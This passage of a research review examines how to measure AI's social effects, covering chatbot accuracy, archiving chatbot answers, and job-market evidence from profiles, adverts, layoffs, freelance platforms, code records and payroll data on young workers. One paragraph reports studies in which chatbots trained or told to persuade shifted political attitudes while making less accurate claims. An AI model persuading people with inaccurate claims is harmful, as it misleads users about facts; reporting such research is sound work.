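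Aral and colleagues describe two experiments in which people using AI search took half as long as those using ordinary search. The AI search users were about as accurate when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. In another experiment, by Aral's own group, adding links and citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were incorrect or invented.

These results are compatible with AISI's, because the average effect depends on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose a right answer lowers belief in a false claim by 10 points and a wrong answer raises it by 20. If 5% of answers are wrong, belief in the claim falls by 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 points on average. If 35% are wrong, it rises by half a point.

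Chatbots' measured error rates vary widely with the questions asked. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a test from late 2025 in which ten leading chatbots endorsed false news claims 35% of the time. The testers had chosen the claims because they were false, so the rate for everyday questions was probably lower. In a BBC test from earlier in 2025, 19% of answers based on BBC articles introduced factual errors. Newer models may do better or worse.

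Chatbots can also be instructed or trained to persuade people. In a separate AISI study, larger models changed people's political attitudes more, and additional training for persuasion increased the effect. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts was the most persuasive strategy, but it also made the model's claims less accurate. In *Just the Facts* (2026), by contrast, conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the chatbots in such experiments have instructions to argue against the theory, and an ordinary chatbot may not do so.

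Trials also measure beliefs soon after a conversation, when people may remember more than they will later. Metaxa and Engler mention research suggesting that people who learn from AI summaries gain shallower knowledge than those who search the web. A trial could test this by asking the same questions again a month later.

### Keeping a record of what chatbots answered

Chatbots have no public archive like those that show what newspaper readers could have seen on any past date. The same question can get different answers on the same day, because models generate text partly at random. Companies also change models and their hidden instructions, sometimes without announcing it, and many chatbots now search the web or use stored information about the user. Donated chat histories preserve some old answers, but only to questions the donors asked.

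Metaxa and Engler therefore propose asking chatbots the same questions every day or week and saving the answers. Most existing tests are run only once. For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), for instance, researchers posed as a "casually curious" user and asked seven chatbots scripted questions about conspiracy theories. Metaxa and Engler's own project, AI Watchman, queries chatbots about hundreds of topics every week. Its results suggest that GPT-4.1 refused more questions related to Israel in August 2025. A month later, GPT-5 seemed to refuse more questions about abortion while Texas was debating a law on abortion medication, and its refusal rate returned to normal a week later.

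A one-week change like this could be chance. A monitor that tests hundreds of topics every week needs the same protection against false alarms as a monitor of Reddit posts. It also has to repeat each question many times. If a chatbot refuses a question 30% of the time, 20 attempts measure that rate only to within about 20 percentage points. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that their findings don't prove what caused the changes.

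Another weakness of scripted questions is that they come from accounts with no history. Real users may get different answers based on their location, earlier chats or stored preferences. Researchers could run several test accounts with different histories and check the results against chats that volunteers donate from the same week.

An archive would record what chatbots told people, but researchers would still have to connect those answers to what people did. Suppose an archive showed that a popular chatbot had given voters in one state the wrong registration deadline for two weeks. Researchers could compare late registrations there with those in similar states where the chatbot had given the right date. Without the archive, they probably wouldn't know which state or weeks to examine.

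## Can job adverts, online profiles and code records measure changes in work?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 115,000 businesses and public agencies every month to estimate how many jobs the country has gained or lost. But the share of employers who respond fell from 61% in April 2015 to 42.6% in March 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*. The survey also can't show whether firms are hiring fewer junior programmers, because it counts jobs by industry. Researchers who want that kind of detail use online profiles, job adverts, layoff announcements, freelance platforms and code repositories.

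### Online profiles and late updates

Revelio Labs, a company that collects profiles from LinkedIn and similar sites, has a sample of about 104 million people, or 65% of the US workforce. Office workers are more likely than manual workers to have a profile, so Revelio weights the data. For example, if a quarter of Vermont's nurses have a profile, each nurse with a profile counts as four workers, according to Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025).

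Many people don't update their profile straight away when they change jobs, especially if they have been dismissed. Revelio also revisits each profile only occasionally. It therefore uses a model to predict the changes that people haven't yet reported, based on how many its earlier snapshots missed. Suppose 1,000 programmers lose their jobs in March and 300 have updated their profiles by April. If 30% is the usual share, the model correctly scales the 300 up to 1,000. But if a weak job market makes people wait longer, and only 200 have updated, the model estimates 667 job losses.

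Counts of new starters have a similar problem. According to Fortune (2023), LinkedIn's hiring rate is the number of members who add a new employer in the same month the job began, divided by all members in the country. Someone who starts on 28 May and adds the job in June doesn't count. If 50,000 members start jobs every month, but the share who add the job that same month falls from 40% to 36%, the hiring rate falls by 10% even though hiring hasn't changed.

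A slip of that size would not explain the largest recent changes. The UK government's *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026) used LinkedIn data to show that entry-level hiring of software engineers was 27% lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, while hiring of retail assistants was 25% higher. A general change in how promptly people update their profiles would not make one fall and the other rise. The government warns that LinkedIn's members are not fully representative and that the figures are not evidence that AI caused the declines.

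Some researchers avoid recent profile data. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) had records up to 2024 but stopped its analysis at 2022 because coverage of job moves worsened after that. This cautious choice leaves out almost the whole period since ChatGPT's release.

Profiles are better at showing broad trends than monthly changes. The Richmond Fed found that from 2022 to 2025, Revelio's estimates of monthly job gains and losses had a correlation of 0.69 with the BLS's, but came within 25% of the official figure in only 22.9% of months. Monthly changes are very small compared with total employment. Revelio's figures imply a workforce of about 160 million, so a gain of 100,000 jobs is only 0.06% of the total. Payroll records don't depend on anyone updating a profile, and estimates from the payroll company ADP came within 25% of the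 official figure twice as often as Revelio's. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to study young workers.

### People who rewrite their old jobs

Even an up-to-date profile can misrepresent past jobs. Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, found that 19.7% of established US LinkedIn users had rewritten the title or description of a job after leaving it. They studied 29 million people who had a profile in 2022 and at least 100 connections by January 2026. They counted only edits made at least 60 days after the person had left, because edits to a current job may reflect real changes in its duties. The median edit came more than four years after the job ended.

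People often edit the past jobs on their online profiles when they want a new job. Among those who changed employers, the rate of such edits rose from 1.1% one year before the move to 2.4% around the time they moved. The rate of edits that added terms such as "AI" or "LLM" to past jobs rose more than sixfold after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

When researchers reconstruct the history of AI skills from today's profiles, these edits make the skills seem to have spread earlier than they did and grown less since. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the 2026 profiles overstate by about 30% how often people mentioned AI in their 2022 jobs. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 job descriptions mentioned AI in 2022 and 5,000 do in 2026, a fivefold increase. If people have since added AI to another 300 of the 2022 descriptions, the 2022 count rises to 1,300 and the increase appears to be only 3.8-fold.

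Profile edits can also make AI experience look more useful than it is. If people add AI to the description of an old job while looking for a new one, a researcher who sees only the final profile may conclude that their AI experience helped them move.

The bias varies between groups of users. About 38% of users under 30 had rewritten an old job on their profile, compared with 10% of those aged 60 or over. The rate was nearly one in three in the technology industry and 71% among AI product managers. Researchers often limit a sample to people with many connections to remove fake and inactive profiles, but this makes the bias worse because well-connected users rewrite more often.

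Bloom and colleagues could detect the edits because Revelio had kept complete snapshots from September 2022 and January 2026, along with a dated record of each change it had detected since August 2020. By undoing the changes one by one, the researchers could approximate what LinkedIn had looked like in any month.

The vintages also contained an error, because in June and July 2024 Revelio's software saved many job descriptions only up to the "See More" link, so thousands of words seemed to disappear. The researchers confirmed the error by comparing edits from July that were collected in different months. Those collected in July shortened descriptions by 22 characters on average, while those collected in August lengthened them by 17. Without this check, the researchers might have mistaken the missing text for a sudden drop in workers' interest in advertising their AI skills.

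### Job adverts

A job advert shows that an employer invited applications, but not that anyone got the job. The same vacancy may appear on the employer's website, several job boards and a staffing agency's page, and collectors of adverts may fail to recognise copies with different wording. Some employers also advertise jobs they don't intend to fill, perhaps to collect CVs for later. Others use one advert to hire ten people. A simplified formula shows how these factors combine:

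open adverts = new vacancies per month × months each stays open × copies of each + adverts with no intended hire

Suppose employers open 1,000 vacancies a month, and each stays open for 1.5 months and is advertised twice. Another 500 adverts are for jobs that employers don't intend to fill. A count of the adverts online at any one time would then be 3,500. If the collector gets better at removing duplicates, so that each vacancy appears 1.6 times on average, the count falls by 17%, to 2,900. If employers instead start closing adverts after one month because they receive so many AI-written applications, it falls by 29%, to 2,500. Employers open the same number of vacancies each month in all three cases.

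Coverage also differs between collectors and can change over time. LinkUp gathers adverts from employers' websites, so its data lean towards larger employers. A collector that adds a job board, or loses access to one, will record a jump or drop in adverts. As with web traffic, researchers can check for this by counting the same sources under the old and new rules.

LinkUp also uses its adverts to estimate monthly job gains and losses. The Richmond Fed found that these estimates had the right direction in 94% of months, but a correlation of only 0.53 with the BLS's estimates. Employment grew in most of those months, so predicting growth every month would also have given the right direction most of the time.

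Evidence from job adverts is more convincing when a separate record of hires shows the same change. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that used GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. All were customers before GitHub launched the business version of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in January 2023. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a regular date set before Copilot was on sale. Firms could adopt Copilot more easily at a review than between reviews, so the dates created a natural experiment.

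A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and their monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower. The hiring figures came from Revelio's profiles. Late profile updates should mostly cancel out in the comparison if new staff at both groups were equally slow to report their jobs. Adverts for technical jobs fell too, which late profile updates can't explain. The adverts stayed open for as long as before, so earlier closing can't explain the fall either.

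The comparison between firms was essential because hiring also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot during the study, from a monthly rate of 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Anyone tracking only total hiring or adverts could easily have attributed that decline to AI as well.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps people find work after a layoff, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They cited AI for 20,992 of these, more than 16 times October's number, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's figures. From January to November they cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total. They cited it for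 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025).

Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) noted that total announced cuts fell by 41% between the two periods. The share that employers attributed to AI therefore rose from about 5% to 21%. This could mean that AI is replacing more people, that employers have become more willing to mention it, or both.

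Employers have reasons to blame job cuts on AI. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating rather than that its sales are weak or that it hired too many people after the pandemic. "AI" is also a vague reason, since it may mean that software already does the work, that managers expect it to do so later, or that the company is cutting staff to pay for its AI spending. Employers that fear a public backlash may instead give another reason for cuts that AI made possible.

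The monthly figures are also very uneven. The sixteenfold jump between October and November more likely came from a few large announcements than from a change in AI's ability to replace workers, which can't have grown that much in a month. Some of the announced plans take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030 (CFi.CN). CME Group (2026) warns that the monthly count does not distinguish immediate layoffs from later ones.

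Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) contrasts employers' claims with labour data that don't support them. The data are a good reason to doubt the claims but don't refute them, because even if AI had caused all 142,393 cuts, they would amount to about 0.09% of a workforce of 160 million, too few to stand out in the national unemployment rate.

Layoff announcements can also miss AI's effects because they don't include jobs that a company decides not to fill. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer technical staff, but no more people left. For announced layoffs, a more useful record would name the tasks that AI had taken over, so that researchers could later check whether the employer had hired people to do them again.

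### Freelance platforms

Freelance platforms provide some of the clearest signs that AI has reduced demand for certain kinds of work. On these websites, clients post short jobs, such as translating a brochure or designing a logo, and freelancers bid for them. *AI and jobs*, a review of research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that demand fell by 20% to 50% for work that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose.

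*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared job posts on a large platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Within eight months, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. After the release of AI image generators, posts for image creation fell 17%.

These are relative changes, so the absolute falls may have been larger or smaller. If writing posts drop from 1,000 to 880 while manual posts rise from 1,000 to 1,100, writing has fallen by 12% in absolute terms but by 20% relative to manual work (0.88/1.10 = 0.80). The relative figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if both kinds of work would have grown at the same rate without AI. It would be too large if clients used the money they saved on writing to post more manual jobs.

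Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed individual freelancers on the platform Upwork and found much smaller changes. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the occupations it affected most got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than other freelancers. Part of the gap between the studies may arise because one counts job posts and the other counts jobs per freelancer. If posts fall by 21% and the number of active freelancers falls by 15%, each remaining freelancer loses only about 7% of their jobs (0.79/0.85 = 0.93).

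Evidence from freelance platforms is relatively clear because clients can react quickly. They don't have to dismiss anyone or wait for a contract to end, and a client who can get a product description from ChatGPT doesn't post the job. The platform records the date and type of each post, and researchers can use types of work unaffected by AI as a negative control for changes to the platform itself.

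The same features make freelance work a poor guide to ordinary employment. A typical freelance job is a single, well-defined task, whereas a staff writer may also interview people, plan a campaign and deal with clients. AI can do some of that work without replacing the employee. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that effects on employment in Denmark were smaller than 1%. A 20% fall in freelance writing jobs therefore shows that AI can replace some paid writing, but not that a fifth of staff writers will lose their jobs.

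### Code records

Programmers leave unusually detailed records of their work. They save their changes in small bundles called commits, and propose larger changes in pull requests, which colleagues usually review before adding them to the main program. Programmers publish a release when a version is ready for users.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had adopted AI tools. They compared each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

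The effect was much smaller for measures closer to a finished product. The table shows each measure's average level after developers had adopted all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of its level without the tools.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Before AI, a commit took human effort, so the number of commits roughly indicated how much work a programmer had done. This no longer holds, because AI can produce commits with little human effort. The figures in the table imply that developers made about 2.2 times as many commits per release as before (2.8/1.3). Anyone still using commits to measure output would report a 180% increase when releases had risen by 30%.

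Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If code and human work have equal weight, which is a simplification, the model for one stage of production is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human work both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If code doubles while human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because people couldn't review and release the code any faster.

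Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because people may not end up using them. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. In most of them, the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The GitHub results also come mainly from public projects and leave out most software that companies write for themselves.

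*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself accounted for a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these understate a gain that grows with use.

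When managers turn a count into a target, staff may raise it without doing more useful work, for instance by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. Output barely changed when the target was announced and rose only after each developer started using AI. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. This growth is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because AI inflates lines of code more than any other measure in the table above.

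Code review also changed. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

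Outsiders can't reliably distinguish AI-written code from human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in AI developers' public projects. This is a minimum, because programmers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. If a popular tool started to label its code as AI-written by default, the measured share would jump even if nobody used AI more.

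Even a perfect measure of output would not show how many programmers companies need. If each programmer ships 30% more software, a company that wants the same amount of software as before needs 23% fewer programmers (1 − 1/1.3), but a company whose customers want 30% more software needs the same number as before.

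## Is AI reducing the hiring of young workers?

AI could reduce young people's employment without layoffs if firms hire fewer of them. American payroll records show a decline that fits this pattern. Researchers disagree about how much of it AI caused, since higher interest rates and remote work affected many of the same jobs at about the same time.

### The payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 revision of their study follows a fixed set of American firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers rank occupations by how much of the work AI could speed up, divide them into five groups, and measure how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

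Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, employment in them would stand at 1.10 times its starting level. It stands at 0.89, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19, or 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages rose by about 6% at these firms, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the researchers see no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

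Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2% between November 2022 and June 2026, so the 19% does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. For every 100 employed in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the others. By June 2026, the numbers were about 51 and 47. By contrast, employment of people aged 35 to 40 at the same firms grew by 11% over the same period.

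The gap also widens when young people take other jobs instead of exposed ones, because one group shrinks while the other grows. Suppose 1,000 young people would otherwise work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. If 50 who would have joined a call centre become care workers instead, the ratio of exposed to other workers is 950/1,050, or 0.905. That is a shortfall of 9.5%, even though the same number of young people have jobs.

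Earlier versions of the study reported headline figures of 13% in August 2025 and 16% in November 2025. Those came from a model that adjusted for changes in each firm's total employment, but the new figure isn't adjusted this way. By the new measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, and it grew by four points over the next 11 months.

Several details fit the idea that AI is responsible. The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them. It also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users in each occupation mostly hand whole tasks to Claude or work on them with it. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. This relationship weakens with age, and working with Claude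 has no clear link to young people's employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience, and young workers have mostly textbook knowledge. Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

*AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a dashboard covering 25,000 firms, on which the researchers' institute, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now updates the main figures every month. Between November 2022 and April 2026, young workers' employment shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Unlike a monitor of chatbot dependence, the dashboard measures its subject directly, because payroll records count the young people these firms employ. But the records don't include why a firm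 hired fewer of them.

### What an AI exposure score measures

Most studies of this question rely on a score that Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in 2024. It starts from a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. People or a language model then judge whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. In the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, GPT-4 did the judging, and a task counts as half if AI would need extra software to help with it:

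score = (tasks AI can speed up by itself + ½ × tasks that need extra software) / all tasks

An occupation with 20 tasks, of which AI could speed up 6 by itself and another 8 with extra software, scores (6 + 8/2)/20 = 0.5.

The exposure score doesn't measure actual use of AI or employers' need for workers, and it stays fixed while jobs change. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) rated the tasks in 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, about 52% of the decline came from firms advertising different jobs and 39% from firms changing the tasks within similar jobs. A junior analyst's job may therefore have become less exposed since the score was calculated, because the employer has removed the tasks that AI does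 well.

A bigger difficulty is that occupations exposed to AI have a lot else in common. They are mostly office jobs, which often require a degree and can often be done from home. Anything else that has hurt such jobs since 2022 will look like an effect of AI.

### Rival explanations in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these possibilities by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other features of each occupation. The analysis covers firms with records since 2018. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

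| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. The jobs most sensitive to them include construction jobs, which have low AI exposure. But this sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms and banks.

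A slump in technology hiring doesn't explain the gap either. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the gap, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. Remote work also explains little in these data, and the gap appears even among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap to 9 points, and the estimate is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. If graduates have had a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poorer teaching during the pandemic, the adjustment is right and 9 points is the better estimate. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as a range. Researchers can't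 narrow that range much with these data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are few exposed and unexposed jobs with similar levels of education to compare.

The trend before ChatGPT is another reason for caution. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020. It had lost that gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and has since fallen about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a pandemic boom should have returned it to its old level and no lower. That is a fair point, but the decline began before ChatGPT and was about as fast then (13 points in roughly 2.4 years) as afterwards (17 points in 3.6 years).

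The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which is small enough to be chance. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey accounts for some of the difference. The payroll sample also contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the country as a whole, so the 19% can't be assumed to apply to all young Americans.

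Finally, some results depend on how the researchers prepare the data. In August 2025, a comparison within firms found a decline of about 11% in the most exposed fifth. Since then, the researchers have added newer data, improved how they link ADP's occupation codes to outside data such as the exposure scores, and filled in missing occupations from workers' own records. With the same model and the revised data, the decline is about 5% and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth changed less, from about 10% to 12%.

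Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe their findings in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* as patterns and say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI caused them.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used monthly unemployment insurance records, which show each claimant's last occupation. They estimated the risk of unemployment in each occupation from January 2015 to October 2025 by dividing the number of claimants from that occupation by the number of people working in it.

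This risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. After the release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

The shrinking advantage follows interest rates closely. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, exposed occupations seemed to do much worse after the launch. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the launch no longer had a significant separate effect, and including it added almost nothing to the model's accuracy.

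This result is weaker evidence against an effect of AI than it sounds. Interest rates stayed at or below 2.5% from 2015 to early 2022, but were close to 4% or higher from ChatGPT's launch to the end of the data. The period of high rates is therefore nearly the same as the period after the launch. The model can separate their effects mainly by using the months in 2022 when rates were rising but ChatGPT had not yet launched, and later changes in rates.

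The records also divide all work into only 22 groups, and the group for office and administrative support includes both customer service agents and mail carriers. If AI reduced the number of customer service agents while parcel deliveries grew, the group as a whole might show no change.

Unemployment insurance records are poorly suited to detecting reduced hiring of young people. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim benefits and so doesn't appear in them. The records also combine all ages. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7% of employment in the payroll sample, so an 11% fall in their number would reduce total employment by less than 1%. Both studies could therefore be right about the data they used.

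Frank and colleagues recognised this problem and also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 started fewer jobs highly exposed to AI than earlier graduates had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. They were also less likely to start well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a weak market for graduates rather than a problem specific to AI.

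In the profiles, earlier graduates who found highly exposed jobs had found them faster than their classmates found other jobs. This pattern seemed to reverse for the classes of 2023 and 2024, but the reversal disappeared when the researchers followed every class for the same number of months. The data ended in December 2024, so they had at first followed recent graduates for less time than earlier ones.

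### ChatGPT's launch as a dividing date

Many studies treat November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, as the date AI arrived in workplaces. But public awareness of AI grew much faster after the launch than firms' use of it. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming notes that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024. He suggests that May 2025, when the programming agent Claude Code was released, would be a better date to test.

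Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, found a compatible result in their November 2025 data. After they adjusted for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline among young workers in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024. They accept that other causes explain at least part of the earlier decline.

Assuming the wrong start date for AI's effect can lead a study to overstate the effect or miss it. Suppose higher interest rates widen the gap by 4 points in 2022 and 4 points in 2023, then have no further effect. AI starts to widen the gap in January 2024 and adds 10 points by mid-2026. A study that attributes all widening after the end of 2022 to AI will report 14 points instead of 10. A study that concludes AI isn't responsible because the gap was already widening in early 2022 will miss all 10.

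The decline began before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused the first part of it, but AI could still have contributed in 2025 and 2026. The payroll gap kept widening in those years while interest rates were falling. This supports AI over interest rates as the explanation, though remote work and changes in education could also have lasting effects.

### Remote work as an omitted variable

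Remote work could have discouraged firms from hiring beginners since 2020. New employees need supervision and learn from the people around them, which is harder when everyone is at home. A firm that hires remotely can also recruit experienced people from across the country instead of training beginners. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues, who found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18% more feedback. Emanuel and colleagues also estimated that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young US graduates since 2019.

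*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) compares remote work and AI as possible explanations for changes in hiring, using records of 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job adverts. The data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. For each occupation, the paper uses an AI exposure score and the share of adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. The two measures have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rank all occupations in the same order. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom.

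With such a strong correlation, a study that looks only at AI can mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If both measures are in standard deviations, its size is easy to calculate:

apparent effect of AI = true effect of AI + correlation × effect of remote work

If AI had no effect and each standard deviation of remote work lowered the junior share of new hires by 2.5 percentage points, an analysis that left out remote work would still appear to show AI lowering that share. Because AI exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.77, the apparent effect would be 0.77 × 2.5, or about 1.9 points per standard deviation of AI exposure. A larger dataset would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

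The usual remedy is to include both measures in the same model, which then compares occupations with similar levels of remote work but different AI exposure. When Lambert and Schindler did this, the estimated effect of AI on the junior share shrank from −1.34 to −0.41 points per standard deviation, while the effect of remote work shrank only from −1.69 to −1.42. A comparison within firms gave much the same result, with the estimated effect of AI shrinking from −1.59 to −0.45.

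The formula reproduces the first set of estimates if the correlation is about 0.66, since −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) ≈ −1.35. The effective correlation may be lower than 0.77 because the model gives more weight to occupations with more hires. For the share of job adverts asking for three years' experience or less, the estimate for AI changed sign once the researchers included remote work.

### Why the better-measured variable tends to win

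A comparison of the effects of two related variables also depends on how well each is measured. The remote-work figure records what employers offered, while the AI score is a judgement about what the technology could do. If the score is a poor guide to how much AI firms use, the analysis may attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

Now suppose the earlier example is reversed, so that remote work has no effect on junior hiring and each standard deviation of actual AI use lowers the junior share by 2.5 points. Nobody has measured actual AI use, so the model uses the AI score and remote work as substitutes for it. Say the AI score's correlation with actual use is 0.70 and remote work's is 0.85, perhaps because firms that moved their work online found AI easier to adopt.

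On its own, the AI score then shows an effect of 0.70 × (−2.5) = −1.75, and remote work shows 0.85 × (−2.5) = −2.13. When the model includes both, the estimate for the AI score is

(−1.75 − 0.77 × (−2.13)) / (1 − 0.77²) ≈ −0.3

The same calculation gives −1.9 for remote work. The table compares the two examples with Lambert and Schindler's first set of estimates, all in percentage points of the junior share.

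| | AI alone | Remote work alone | AI, with both included | Remote work, with both included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example where only remote work matters | −1.9 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Example where only AI matters | −1.8 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Lambert and Schindler | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

The real estimates resemble both examples, so they can't tell us which one is closer to the truth.

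Lambert and Schindler addressed part of this objection by simulating random errors in the AI score. They found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. But the simulations don't cover non-random errors like those in the second example, where the score is too high for some occupations because they are office jobs, which also makes them suitable for remote work.

Lambert and Schindler also matched firms on both kinds of exposure, then compared those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that hadn't. Junior hiring later fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs. This is better evidence than an occupational score because it is based on what each firm did. But other research, cited by both Forked Lightning and the payroll study, found that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt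 AI later. If so, some of the difference could come from AI. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable measure of AI adoption, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI.

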